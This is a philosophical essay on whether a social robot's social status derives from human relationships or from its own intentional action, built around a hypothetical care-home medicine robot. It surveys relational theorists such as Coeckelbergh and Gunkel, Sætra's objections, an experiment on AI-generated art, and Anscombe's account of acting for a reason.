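# Whether a robot's social status comes from human relationships or from its own intentional action

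## What it means for a robot to have a social status

Engineers build social robots to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social cues. These robots already work as companions and teaching aids, and in the care of old people. People greet them, thank them, blame them and give them jobs. Philosophers, lawyers and roboticists disagree about whether this treatment gives a robot a social status. On the relational account, a robot becomes a participant in social life when people relate to it as one. On the intentional account, it can be a participant only if it acts on decisions of its own. Being a participant in this sense falls far short of having personhood or human rights, but it bears on everyday matters, such as whether a robot can make a promise and who is responsible for it when something goes wrong.

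In a hypothetical care home, a robot brings the evening medicine. It stops at each door, says good evening and holds out a cup of pills. The residents greet it by name. One night it withholds a resident's cup because the label does not match the resident's record, and the resident tells it off.

Defenders of the relational and intentional accounts disagree about what would make the robot someone who can be told off. A defender of the relational account can point out that the residents wait for the robot and talk to it every evening, and complain when it is late, as they would with a member of the household. A defender of the intentional account will look at the one odd night. Children talk to teddy bears too, although the bears take no part in anything, so on this view the residents are justified in treating the robot as a participant only if it decided something at the door that night.

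The verb "withholds" normally describes human action. The philosopher Seibt, in *Robophilosophy*, observes that roboticists borrow such verbs, including "answer", "recognize", "deliver" and "greet", and apply them to machines as metaphors, at best qualified by "as if". The same evening's events can easily be described without borrowed verbs. A scanner read a code, a program compared it with a list, the comparison failed and the gripper stayed shut. The two camps disagree about whether the robot literally withholds anything, and about whether it must do so to have a social status.

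The usual definition of a robot does not cover social status. According to Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, researchers who define the word usually mean an embodied machine that takes in information through sensors and responds through actuators (motors, grippers, wheels) to perform some task. The slogan is "sense, plan, act". A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round a chair fits this definition, so even simple behavior counts as acting in this sense. A social robot must also be designed to deal with people in interpersonal ways, though it need not look human. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, responds to people in a way that some of them find soothing. The medicine robot qualifies because of its greeting. Its label check does not make it social, since a silent dispensing cabinet could run the same check. The part of the machine that makes it social is therefore different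 from the part that might make it a decider, which is one reason the two camps so easily misunderstand each other.

A social status is a standing in a community that changes what others may do to, expect of or demand from its bearer. Expecting something *of* someone differs from expecting *that* something will happen. Residents are annoyed if the lift fails to come, but they have a complaint against the night nurse if she fails to come, because they expect it of her. Nyholm retells a case from Yorick Wilks in which a care robot gives an elderly woman wrong advice on what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill. When someone complains, the company points to small print in which it denies all blame and tells customers to use the robot at their own risk. The robot's role invited people to expect something of it, although the company had sold it as an appliance.

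### Patients, agents and participants

Moral philosophy distinguishes a moral patient, a being that others can wrong, from a moral agent, a being that can do right or wrong and has to answer for it. Nyholm takes the pairing from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, for whom every moral situation has at least an initiator and a receiver. Nyholm also reports Vincent Müller's view that a robot is not a moral patient. On this view, someone who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot, just as no one can wrong a pencil or a toaster.

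Being able to be wronged and being held responsible do not always go together. Adults can wrong an infant, yet nobody blames an infant for screaming all night. A company is nearly the opposite case, since it signs contracts and can be sued and fined but cannot suffer, although its staff and shareholders can. In *Other Problems*, the communications scholar Gunkel allows that corporations may be among the entities people count as subjects rather than mere objects. Neither case settles anything about robots. An infant belongs to a family from its first day, before it has decided anything, which seems to support the relational account, but one could reply that the family is dealing with a future decider. A company acts without a mind of its own, but only because people with minds act for it.

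Philosophers disagree about whether robots can be moral agents or moral patients. Nyholm reports that Floridi thinks they can be agents but not patients, that Carissa Véliz thinks they can be neither because they lack consciousness, and that many others think they can be both. Floridi's own view is hard to determine, because Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, quotes him defending, in 2002, the idea that all information objects, presumably including robots, have some minimal moral value and so can be moral patients.

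Participation is a third kind of social status. *Strong* social subjecthood is the standing of a person with full moral rights, such as an adult human. *Weak* social subjecthood means counting as a participant in social life, and not only as a thing in it, without being a person or having full rights. The behaviour of people who own robot dogs suggests that the weak kind is worth distinguishing. Nyholm recounts that when Sony stopped supporting older models of its robot dog AIBO, some owners in Japan held funerals for them. Harris describes a 2003 study in which Batya Friedman and colleagues coded what members of online AIBO forums wrote about the dog. Only 12% of the members affirmed that it had moral standing, about 3% wrote that it had or should have rights, and 1% wrote that it was morally blameworthy. These were enthusiasts writing whatever came to mind, so those who didn't mention rights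 weren't necessarily denying them, and the mourners and the forum members may have been different people. Still, someone can treat a machine as part of the household without believing that it is owed anything.

Saudi Arabia, by contrast, made Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, an honorary citizen. That title is formally at the strong end of the scale, but Sophia received it without anything like the daily dealings that the medicine robot has with the people on its corridor.

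"Weak social subjecthood" is not a settled term, and the question it names comes up in several debates that are not always connected. The largest is about moral standing, or which beings deserve consideration for their own sake, and a related one is about legal personality. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) introduces both with a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament that robots might need to count as "electronic persons", and covers relational ethics under a separate heading. Some of the contributors whose essays it presents want a status between person and thing. Among them, Mocanu proposes a gradient of legal personhood, and Navon draws on Maimonides and the ancient law on servants and their masters.

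Seibt discusses the question in terms of sociality. On her reading, much of the Western tradition holds that self-consciousness, freedom, intentionality and moral autonomy come together, and that only beings with all four can be social. She proposes treating sociality as a matter of degree and describing precisely the types and degrees that an interaction between a human and a robot can reach. Weak social subjecthood makes sense only if something like her proposal is right, because if being social requires all four capacities, a robot that lacks any of them can't be social even to a lesser degree.

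Others write about agency. *Агентность систем искусственного интеллекта* (Зайкова, 2024), a Russian commentary on a Kantian view of robot ethics, describes a shift of emphasis in the meaning of the word, from autonomy of intention and action towards technical autonomy and the machine's social effect on people. A roboticist and a Kantian can therefore differ over whether to call the medicine robot an agent only because they use the word differently. There is also a debate about recognition, which means treating another as a being whose standing and judgement count.

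Showing that a robot deserves moral consideration does not show that it participates in society, or vice versa. On most views, a wild bear has moral standing but takes no part in human society, while a company takes part in a great deal of it but has no welfare to protect.

### From robot rights to the relational turn

The idea of rights for robots is about as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, where artificial workers revolt against their makers. Harris traces the scholarly discussion to Hilary Putnam's 1964 remark about the "civil rights of robots", legal and futurist papers from the 1980s and 1990s, and the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, which dates from 1999. Discussion grew in the 2000s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Time* magazine in 2000 that people would want to extend human rights to some robots. Most of these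 authors assumed that a robot would earn its rights through its capacities, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Machine ethics, a field that Anderson, Anderson and Armen launched with a workshop paper in 2004, studied how machines should behave towards people but not the reverse. The "relational turn", which starts from people's relations with a robot instead of the robot's properties, began in 2006, when Søraker proposed a relational theory of moral status and Gunkel published his first article on what he called "the machine question". In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, apparently the first to use the label "social-relational", argued for giving some social robots some consideration because of how they appear to people within actual relationships, without requiring proof of what goes on inside them. Gunkel's *Robot Rights*, the first book wholly on the subject, followed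 in 2018.

The relational turn did not win over the whole field. Harris searched the text of 270 publications and found "rights" in 235 of them but "social-relational" in only 42. The count for "rights" is high partly because the publications were collected through searches on that theme. The argument continues. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a relational framework for moral standing in interactions with AI generally. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) describes the robot-rights debate as a mixture of traditions with no unified position, and argues that it can draw attention away from harm that automated systems do to people. This criticism applies to some relational arguments as well as to those that start from the robot's properties.

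### Three meanings of "derives from"

Relational authors often say that status *derives from* relationships. *Dangerous liaisons*, a paper on social AI, summarizes the relational turn for humans as the view that their moral status derives from the interactions and practices through which people come to value one another. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, call a robot's moral significance "dependent upon and derived from its integration into social reality". They also write that moral standing "emerges" from relationships and that people "confer" it. These claims are not obviously the same. "Derives from" can mean at least three things, two of which pose no problem for the intentional account.

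Saying that a robot's status comes from relationships can mean that relationships *cause* it. Parents talk to a baby as if it understood them long before it does, and partly because of this, it comes to understand. The relationship produces a capacity, and the status may depend on that capacity. Something similar could happen with a robot in a care home. Suppose the manufacturer uses years of conversation with residents to improve the robot, until a later version has reasons of its own. The residents' friendliness would then have helped cause its status. A defender of the intentional account can accept all of this.

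A robot's social status can be evidence that it makes its own decisions. The residents see the robot every evening and the engineers do not, so if the residents have come to treat it as something that makes up its own mind, perhaps they have noticed something. The evidence is poor, though. Nyholm points out that people see faces in random patterns and social meaning in the movements of geometric shapes, and an engineer with the source code could correct all the residents. This reading, too, does not weaken the intentional account, because it treats the residents' view as fallible evidence of whether the robot made a decision.

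Saying that a robot's social status comes from human relationships can also mean *constitution*, the view that having the status consists in standing in those relationships. Similarly, a woman chairs a meeting because the members accept her as chair, and no examination of her brain could reveal that she was never really the chair. If weak social subjecthood works like this, the engineer's source code is irrelevant to whether a robot has it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh come close to this reading when they treat the morally relevant properties as an outcome of social interaction instead of its starting point, and when they describe the status that a community's declarations help to create as a social fact.

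The three readings are easy to confuse. *Thinking unwise a relational u turn*, a paper on the relational approach to robot rights, gives the example of an animal that people name, take in and pet. They may come to think of it as one of the family, and then revise the status they first gave it. Perhaps petting the animal made them fonder of it and changed their opinion, but not the animal's standing. Perhaps living with it taught them what it had been like all along. Or perhaps being one of the family is nothing more than being treated this way. The example fits all three readings, as does the medicine robot with its name and nightly greetings.

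Only the constitutive reading makes the relational and intentional accounts rivals. On that reading, the strict relational account holds that being a participant consists in people relating to the robot as one, so their relating to it this way is enough. The intentional account holds that a robot cannot be a participant without making its own decisions, whatever exactly counts as a decision. The two accounts can agree that a robot participates if it both has a place among people and makes decisions. They disagree about a medicine robot that has a place among the residents of a corridor but decided nothing when its gripper stayed shut. The relational account counts this robot as a participant, while the intentional account implies that the residents are mistaken about it.

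One compromise is that relationships constitute social status, but only for beings that can make decisions, much as a club elects its members but considers only adults. This view is coherent and may be attractive for other reasons, but it leads to the same conclusion as the intentional account in the disputed case, because a robot that makes no decisions is ineligible for social status whatever its relationships.

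## Status derived from how people relate to the robot

Defenders of the relational account usually begin by criticizing the usual way of deciding who has which status. In this method, which they call the properties approach, one first identifies the property that gives a status, then checks whether the entity has it. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, reduces this approach to a syllogism.

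- Whatever has property P has status S.
- Entity E has property P.
- So E has status S.

His example comes from animal ethics. Tom Regan thinks the property that matters is being the "subject of a life", while Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, thinks it is the capacity to suffer. They disagree about P but use the same method, as do philosophers who ask whether a robot is conscious. The intentional account also uses this method, with acting on one's own decisions as P and being a participant in social life as S.

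The syllogism makes P sufficient for S, so it can't show that an entity without P lacks S. Denying S to the medicine robot also requires the premise that *only* entities with P have S, which the intentional account adds. Since the relational critics mostly object to exclusion, their real target is this extra premise.

Coeckelbergh doubts both premises of the short form. Nobody can observe consciousness directly, in a robot or a person, so the claim that E has P is always open to dispute. There is also no "Book of Values" that lists which property earns which status. He also treats robots as the latest in a series of excluded others that includes slaves, foreigners, women and animals. Following Gunkel, he argues that the word "machine" has itself been used to exclude since Descartes, who classed animals and the human body with machines and set the soul apart. On this view, a philosopher who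 calls the medicine robot a mere machine has already taken a moral position.

The sceptical argument proves too much, because if doubt about other minds undermined a robot's claim to a status, it would undermine the night nurse's claim too. Coeckelbergh more or less concedes this. He accepts Steve Torrance's comment that the demand for certainty is itself Cartesian, and says he has only shown that the standard approach fails on its own terms. But if certainty isn't required, the properties theorist can rely on weaker evidence. There are good reasons to think that a cat feels pain and no comparable reasons to think that a dispensing cabinet does.

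The history raises problems for both views. People used properties to exclude others, often by denying that the others had them. Yet Coeckelbergh himself says that Western culture "emancipated" slaves, women and some animals through the syllogism. Reformers pointed out that the excluded could in fact talk, reason or suffer.

Owners of Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and elderly people who use Paro know that they have a machine, but they still take care that it doesn't fall, stroke it and talk to it as they would to a baby or a pet. Properties theorists can say only that these people behave as if something false were true. Coeckelbergh's stronger objection is that this reply explains nothing and makes every response but one look childish. He is right that the behaviour needs an explanation, but the explanation need not give the robot a status. For example, people cry at films while knowing that they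 are watching actors, and nobody concludes from this that the characters have standing.

### The relational argument step by step

Coeckelbergh does not lay out his alternative as a formal argument, but its steps are easy enough to reconstruct.

1. By the time someone wonders about a robot's standing, the robot already appears to them as something, such as a machine, a pet or a companion.
2. How it appears depends on relations: this person's dealings with it, and the language, habits and culture in which those dealings take place.
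3. No way of appearing is the correct one in advance, and "mere machine" is only one of them.
4. So a robot's standing is not a fact about the robot taken by itself. It grows within the relations, and a robot to which people relate as a participant is one.

Few people would deny the first two steps. A visitor who hears the staff call the medicine robot "she" will approach it differently from one who has just read the service manual.

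The first problem is the claim that no appearance is correct in advance. In *Response*, a reply to six commentaries on his work, Coeckelbergh (2022) addresses Leon Pezzica's worry that a relational view leaves no room for the idea of deception. He answers that an elderly woman who takes Paro for a live seal really is deceived. Her experience is real, and so are the sounds Paro makes, but "it just is not such an animal". This answer is sensible, but it commits him to the view that at least one way of seeing Paro is wrong, whatever relations have formed around it. If people can be wrong that Paro is a seal, perhaps they can also be wrong that it is a participant.

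A relationalist can fairly answer that participation may be more like chairing a meeting than like being a seal. Someone can become chair simply because the members accept them, but treating Paro as a seal can't make it one, because being a seal is a matter of biology. If participation does depend on acceptance in this way, step 3 can hold for participation even though it fails for seals. This defence is harder to extend to moral standing, which Coeckelbergh and Gunkel mostly write about, because whether Paro can be hurt looks much more like the question of whether it is a seal.

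Step 4 also jumps from how people know about standing to what standing is. A doctor learns about a patient's pain through what the patient says and does, but the pain doesn't consist of those words and actions. Similarly, people might learn about a robot's standing only through their relations with it, and the standing could still be something else. The relationalist needs a further reason to think that the standing is nothing more than the relation. There is such a reason for the chair, since everyone can see what the office consists in, but whether the medicine robot's standing is only relational is the question in dispute.

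Coeckelbergh is wary of the final step. He starts from relations between entities, of the kind that ecologists and Marxists describe, but warns that "relations" could become another abstraction with its own new moral science. He would rather study the relation between the person who ascribes a status and the thing that receives it. When Cheryce von Xylander read his work as a plea for robot rights, he replied that he had wanted to describe how people evaluate robots. In 2013 he doubted, from his experience of the robots of the time, that relations with robots would ever support the full ethical relation he had in mind. The strict relational account, on which people's treatment of the robot is enough, therefore goes further than Coeckelbergh, its best-known defender, does in these two papers. His 2025 paper with Gunkel comes closer to it.

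### Gunkel's encounter and Coeckelbergh's form of life

Gunkel takes his version of the argument from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. On Levinas's view, we owe a stranger a response as soon as we encounter his "face", before we establish that he has a mind. Levinas reserved this for human beings, but Gunkel extends it to animals, the environment and machines. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) quotes Gunkel as holding that people are "obliged to respond" to others before they know anything about their inner workings.

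A resident in the corridor hears the robot say "good evening" and says it back before she has had time to think about its software. For Gunkel, the moral question begins with her answer, and a later explanation of the robot's circuits does not cancel it.

It is hard to say which things have a face. A human response isn't enough to show that something has one, since people also answer a ringing telephone. If having a face means having eyes and a voice, then status depends on the robot's properties again. According to Lima and colleagues, Gunkel warns against turning the face into an ontological property, that is, a feature of what the thing is. But without such a feature he has only people's responses to go on, and these can differ, since one resident may answer the robot while another ignores it.

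Coeckelbergh accepts the comparison with Levinas but departs from him in two ways. Like Gunkel, he extends the relation to non-humans, though he leaves undecided whether any robot has a face. He also thinks the meeting of an "I" and a "you" is too small a unit of analysis. In his view, what a robot can appear to be depends on how people talk about robots, how they live together, what their technology can do and what their religion encourages them to see. He calls this background a "form of life", a term from Wittgenstein. He thinks it explains why Pleo's owners treat the robot dinosaur one way and talk about it another. Modern Western culture, on his account, divides the world into people and things, so the owners have no respectable words for what they do with Pleo.

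When the care home gets its robot, the first greeting can already matter morally on Gunkel's version. On Coeckelbergh's, what the robot can be at that point depends on whether the staff call it "it" or give it a name, and on whether a visiting daughter laughs when her father thanks it. He notes that other people in a nursing home may encourage or condemn a resident's relation with a robot. He prefers to say that a status grows, because nobody fully controls the process. On his view, moral thinking about robots can change only when these wider relations do, so an official title like Sophia's citizenship is a poor substitute for changes in those relations.

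Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers of robotics neglect practical knowledge, and he compares them to Jacques Derrida, who wrote at length about being naked in front of his cat and wondering how she saw him. The feminist theorist Donna Haraway replied that Derrida probably knew very well how to greet this cat every morning and that it was a pity he made no philosophical use of that knowledge. Residents and nurses have what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it, and Coeckelbergh sees no reason to discount theirs in advance.

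Tacit knowledge of the medicine robot would count in favour of its being a participant only if it were knowledge of how to deal with a participant. Nobody can tell whether it is that kind of knowledge from how smoothly people deal with the robot. A driver also has tacit knowledge of an old car, such as exactly when to ease off the clutch, but that is knowledge of how to handle a car.

### The robot as quasi-other

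In 2011 Coeckelbergh took the word "quasi-other" from the philosopher of technology Don Ihde to describe what a social robot becomes for the people who talk to it. A quasi-other appears to them as someone to address, although they know it is not a person. As a robot becomes a quasi-other, people move from calling it "it" to "he" or "she", and finally address it as "you". In his view, saying "you" to the robot helps to shape the relation as well as describe it, because the word brings expectations, such as that the robot will answer.

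In *The Quasi-Other as a Sobject*, Ullmann (2022) objects to the prefix "quasi" because anyone who uses it must keep comparing the robot with a human being. She proposes "sobject", a blend of subject and object, for technical objects with which people can have deeper relations than with ordinary ones. Using this term, researchers can study a resident's attachment to the medicine robot in its own right rather than as a defective friendship.

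Coeckelbergh largely accepts the criticism, but says that "subject" still makes most readers think of a human being. Calling the robot a quasi-person inevitably makes its status look like a lesser version of a person's and raises the question of what is missing, whereas a sobject may lack nothing. But "sobject" means only that people relate to the robot more deeply than to a kettle, and leaves open whether it participates in anything. Ullmann's objection also applies to the idea of weak social subjecthood, which defines a robot's place by subtracting from a person's.

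Hasse (2022), in *Language and Robots*, thinks Coeckelbergh has the direction of change wrong. People first know robots from films and stories, she argues, so they expect something human-like and are willing to embrace it. By spending time with an actual robot, they learn that it is quite foreign and, in the end, merely a machine. They would then go from calling the robot "you" to calling it "it".

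If Hasse is right, the people with the most experience of robots see them as mere machines. This is a serious problem for a view that puts lived relations above laboratory knowledge, because a relationalist who defers to experience should defer to these people. Her word "learn" also matters, because people can learn only what is true. If residents *learn* that the robot is a machine, it was already one on the evenings when they thanked it. A strict relationalist has to say that they *came to see it* as a machine, and that its status changed when they did.

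In his reply, Coeckelbergh grants most of this. He says his earlier paper lacked a sense of time, and that people may well lose interest in a voice assistant such as Alexa after a few months, or find other uses for it. But he doesn't accept that he and Hasse are moving in opposite directions, because stories are language too. On her own account, then, language shapes the robot before anyone meets it, and experience then changes the language. The reply successfully defends his claim that words and interactions shape each other, but it doesn't show that the process leads to companionship. Neither he nor Hasse gives numbers on how often people follow the path she describes.

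### Ecology, ubuntu and relational continuity

Relational views of status are older than social robots. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, follows others in tracing them to the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, the founder of deep ecology. Næss saw each being as a node in a field of relations and held that even ticks and midges have an equal right to flourish. Robots fit less easily into this network than they might seem to because, as Sætra points out, artificial life has no obvious function in it. Midges feed birds, for example, but it is hard to say what in an ecosystem would suffer if someone removed Paro.

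Palmer, an environmental ethicist whose starting point Sætra finds in ecofeminism, offers a more usable account, arguing that actual interactions create responsibilities. On such a view, a farmer who breeds sheep owes them winter feed that nobody owes to wild deer, because the farmer made the sheep dependent. Applying this view to the care home would mean asking what the residents and the robot have actually done together. Palmer's examples concern animals, however, and a sheep already has a welfare that the farmer can damage. The farmer's relation to the sheep therefore determines who owes them something, but need not explain why sheep can be owed anything at all.

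In another 2022 paper, Coeckelbergh drew on ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa, to build a relational framework for robotics across cultures. People often sum up ubuntu in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The saying suits the relational view because it makes personhood something one acquires through others rather than an inner possession. On a common reading, though, one becomes a person by treating others with generosity and respect, so the relation makes demands on both sides. A robot that only receives greetings meets at most half of them. Whether handing out pills counts towards the other half depends on whether the robot is helping someone or only moving a cup, which is a question for the intentional account.

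In 2013 Coeckelbergh also recommended looking for traces of animism, the experience of things as alive or inhabited, in modern technological culture as well as in non-Western ones. The funerals that owners in Japan held for their AIBO robot dogs are a natural example. A funeral depends more on mourners than on a theory of the dead dog's mind, and by holding one, the owners gave the dog a social status that no engineer had built into it. These funerals don't by themselves show that the Japanese believe in robot souls. Coeckelbergh insists that cultures are always changing, and the same culture can include people who hold funerals for robots and people who throw them away.

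*Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* (Liu and Wang, 2026) is the newest attempt to specify which relations count. Liu and Wang criticise the properties approach, existing relational ethics, and ethical behaviourism, the view that outward behaviour is enough to ground a status. They propose that a robot's moral status should depend on its relational continuity, meaning how irreplaceable it is in a network of social relations. They assess this along three dimensions: interaction embeddedness, functional dependency and emotional connection.

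The medicine robot would rank high on this scheme because it is part of every evening, the residents depend on it for their pills, and some of them are fond of it. Sophia would rank low, and so would the medicine robot on its first Monday. Liu and Wang differ here from Gunkel, for whom a single meeting can matter. The scheme also gives researchers something to measure.

Liu and Wang's criterion is weakest on irreplaceability. If the manufacturer swaps the robot for another of the same model, with the same voice and stored conversations, and the residents don't notice, the network goes on as before. It is then unclear which machine had the status, or whether the old one lost anything. Functional dependency is a problem too. Residents on the third floor depend on the lift every day, and a dialysis patient depends on a machine far more than anyone depends on a greeting. If dependency counted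 by itself, the lift would be a participant. If it counts only together with emotional connection, then status depends mostly on affection. An old man whom nobody would miss is also easily replaced in every network he belongs to, yet he is no less a member of society. Liu and Wang could reply that their criterion is only for robots, but they would then need to explain why robots and people should be tested differently.

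### Whether relations are properties in disguise

One of Sætra's three objections is that relationalism is a "camouflaged" form of the properties approach, because how people relate to a thing depends on its properties. People greet the medicine robot but not the boiler because the robot has a voice, moves at walking pace and stops at the door. Sætra imagines someone who claims not to care about species and to judge others only by how well he relates to them. This person will probably give standing to the same beings as before, because he relates best to beings with human properties. Engineers who build social robots know this and give them features that prompt social responses.

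Relational authors do not deny that a robot's characteristics have an influence. Pezzica told Coeckelbergh that these characteristics, as well as language, help to construct the robot, and Coeckelbergh agreed. Josh Gellers, a legal scholar who defends an explicitly relational approach to robot rights, goes further. According to Sætra, he accepts that the approach must include properties to some extent, even though this brings back some of the problems with relying on them.

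But influence is not enough to establish Sætra's conclusion. A candidate's charm may win her the election, but the votes make her mayor, and an equally charming person who did not stand is not mayor. Similarly, the robot's voice may cause the residents to treat it as a participant, but being a participant consists in being treated as one. Consider two robots of the same model, with the same voice, program and capacity for charm, one working in the corridor and the other standing in its box in the basement. A properties theorist must give them the same status, while a strict relationalist must give them different ones.

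Sætra partly anticipates this. He imagines someone who has developed a rapport with one Paro. If only actual relations count, that person has responsibilities to this Paro and to no others. If the *potential* for relations counts, every Paro deserves consideration, but the potential to attract people is a property that all Paros share. His charge that relationalism is a camouflaged appeal to properties therefore succeeds against relationalists who want to protect robots by type, as laws and rights usually do. It fails against relationalists who count only actual relations and accept that a robot still in its box has no status.

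Sætra also points out that the relations worth considering in care ethics and the relational ethics of animals run both ways. In robot ethics, they run from people to the robot, and what goes on inside the robot seems not to matter. A relationalist must explain why such a one-sided relation is social. If she requires mutuality, she has to ask what the robot can contribute, and Sætra thinks even the most sophisticated robots would then fail. Otherwise, she has to distinguish relating to something as a participant from merely being attached to it. The pronouns Coeckelbergh discusses are one possible test, but people also say "you" to cars without treating them as participants.

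Sætra's main thesis is the broader claim that relationalism is anthropocentric, because it makes every standing depend on human perceptions. This is accurate, and it undermines the defenders' claim that relationalism is a way past anthropocentrism. It matters less for weak social subjecthood, because participation in human society is already human-centred, and it would be odd if such participation did not depend at all on human practices.

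### An experiment with machine-made pictures

The relational argument suggests that people who interact with a machine will come to rate its standing more highly. Lima and colleagues tested this in 2021, using an image-generating program instead of a robot. They reasoned that art is a social practice in which painters, dealers, critics and the public all help decide what counts as art. They also thought the pictures might act as the program's "face" in Gunkel's sense.

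The team used StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on paintings, to make 200 pictures, and a team member trained in art chose 58. Forty-five people then looked at 20 pictures each and guessed whether a program or a human artist had made them. The team kept the ten that divided opinion most evenly. Five were landscapes, four were portraits and one was abstract.

In the first of the two main studies, 140 people priced the ten pictures at anything from nothing to $10,000 and answered questions about the program's mind. One group answered before seeing the pictures and the other afterwards. Both groups rated the program's agency (capacities such as thought and planning) and experience (capacities such as feeling pain or happiness) from 0 to 4. If contact with the pictures raised the program's standing, the group that saw them first should have given it higher ratings.

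| Rating of the program (0 to 4) | Questions before pictures | Questions after pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 1.97 | 1.74 |
| Experience | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Ability to create art | 2.38 | 2.77 |
| Ability to experience art | 0.88 | 1.29 |

The differences in agency and experience were not statistically significant. The differences in the two artistic abilities were barely significant, and they disappeared when the team controlled for the prices each participant had given the pictures.

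The second study, with a new sample of 263 people after exclusions, tested Coeckelbergh's idea that a machine might gain standing because others value it. After pricing a picture, participants saw what other people had supposedly thought it was worth, which was either the true median from the first study or a figure three times higher or lower. They also rated six new statements about the program's moral status, including that it "can have rights" and "deserves moral consideration". The average rating was 1.17 out of 4 and did not differ between the groups. The only reliable difference was in the opposite direction from what the relational account predicts. People who had seen inflated prices rated the program's agency lower (1.31) than people who rated it before seeing any pictures (1.86).

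These null results are weak evidence against the relational account. Looking at ten landscapes and portraits on a screen is not much of a relationship, as Lima and colleagues admit, and they also doubt that their findings extend to social robots. They recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The low prices in the second study were also a weak treatment, since people who saw them revised their own prices about as much as people who saw the true medians. Finally, the questionnaire could miss a change in how people behave because it records only what they say, and Coeckelbergh's point about Pleo is that people say it is a machine but treat it as more.

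Lima and colleagues give more weight to an unexpected result from their first study. People who had just answered questions about the program's mind priced its pictures at $2,149 on average, compared with $3,244 among people who priced them first. The researchers conclude that thinking about a machine's mind can affect how people interact with it, so properties and relations may be intertwined. That would support Sætra, at least on the causes. But the effect did not recur in the second study, where the group that answered first and the group that saw the true medians gave nearly the same prices. The team suspects that seeing other people's prices masked the effect. The original finding remains tentative until someone replicates it.

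A better test would be to observe how people treat robots they have lived with. Lima and colleagues mention anecdotes, collected by the robot ethicist Kate Darling, of people who wanted to protect social robots after interacting with them. Coeckelbergh recalls an experiment in which Darling gave participants a story about a robot and observed how they then treated it, which at least measures conduct. Researchers could go further by comparing corridors in a care home over a year, recording who greets the robot in the first week and who still does in the last. This would also test Hasse's prediction. It could not show that being greeted *makes* the robot a participant, because defenders of the two accounts could accept the same counts of greetings and still disagree about that.

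### When people disagree or lose interest

In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island treats a volleyball as a companion. Sætra uses this example to ask who decides which relations confer standing. If each person's own experience decides, the volleyball has standing, and so perhaps does a child's security blanket. If someone else decides, the relationalist must say who that is and what criteria they should use, and those criteria seem to depend on the object's own properties.

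Coeckelbergh had addressed the general worry eight years earlier. He accepts that there can be several truths about a robot, but holds that some ways of constructing its status are better than others. He says people have to compare them in particular situations, using stories and experience as well as principles, and that no theory can settle the matter beforehand. This is a believable description of how people argue about such things, but a weak reply to Sætra, because Coeckelbergh doesn't say what makes one construction better than another. A resident who thinks the robot is a member of the household and a nurse who thinks it is a piece of talking equipment could both accept everything he says and be no closer to agreement.

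A relationalist can strengthen the account by basing status on a community's practice instead of each person's feelings. A chair needs the collective acceptance of the members, and she remains chair even if one of them does not accept her. Likewise, the people on the corridor could make the robot a participant through their shared practice, whatever a single nurse thinks. The volleyball would then have no such status, since one man alone on an island is not a community. This version has borderline cases, such as a corridor that is evenly divided, but so does chairing a meeting. Its drawback is that a resident whose only regular company is the robot cannot make it a participant by himself, though the relational account seemed most humane for him.

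Loss of interest is a harder case for the relational account. Suppose the home buys a large television, and within a month nobody greets the robot or looks up when it says good evening. Its program hasn't changed, but on the strict relational account the robot has stopped being a participant. That would be the right result for the chair of a committee, who stops being chair once nobody accepts them as one. For a human being it would be only half right. When a village shuns a man, he loses his place in its life, and the relational account describes this well. But the villagers also wrong him. If his standing consisted entirely in how they treated him, they could no longer wrong him once they had turned away. Similarly, abolitionists thought that slaves already had moral standing while their owners treated them as property.

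The relational account works best for statuses that a community can give and take back without wronging the bearer. A place on the corridor could be one of these if no one can wrong the robot. If someone can, the residents might wrong it by ignoring it for a television, and their loss of interest could not settle whether they had.

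## Status derived from the robot's own decisions

Defenders of the intentional account base the robot's status on something that a new television cannot change. They hold that the medicine robot takes part in the life of the corridor only if it does things there in the same sense that the night nurse does. This argument has no single author.

1. To take part in social life is to do things to and with other people, such as greeting them, helping them or refusing them something.
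2. Doing something, as opposed to merely moving, requires intention.
3. An intention rests on reasons that the agent itself has.
4. So a robot without reasons of its own does nothing to or with anyone, and takes no part.

Step 1 seems to exclude infants and residents with dementia so advanced that they no longer initiate any action, yet both groups belong. The best reply is that they are persons, and that personhood, the strong status, brings the weak status with it. A robot lacks the strong status, so it would have to gain the weak one through its own actions.

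Step 2 requires only that some part of the behaviour be intentional, so it allows for things people do without meaning to. Suppose a nurse drops a tray and wakes everyone on the corridor. Philosophers of action usually say that she was carrying the tray intentionally, and that waking everyone was part of the same episode under another description. A burst pipe can also wake everyone, but nothing it does is intentional under any description.

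### Acting for a reason

*Agency of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Zaykova, 2024), a Russian commentary on Kantian robot ethics, distinguishes the "standard conception" of action from the "standard theory". The standard conception holds that intentional action is more basic than action in general, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds an explanation of intentional action, usually that the right mental states and events cause the behaviour.

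Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the classic source for the conception. Biggs (2018), in *Non-human intention and meaning-making*, lists the three things she distinguished: an intention to do something later, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action itself. Anscombe identified intentional action as action for which one can ask "Why?" and expect a reason. The nurse who holds back a cup can answer that the label is wrong. If someone asks why she is standing on a resident's slipper, she may say that she hadn't noticed, and then the question no longer applies.

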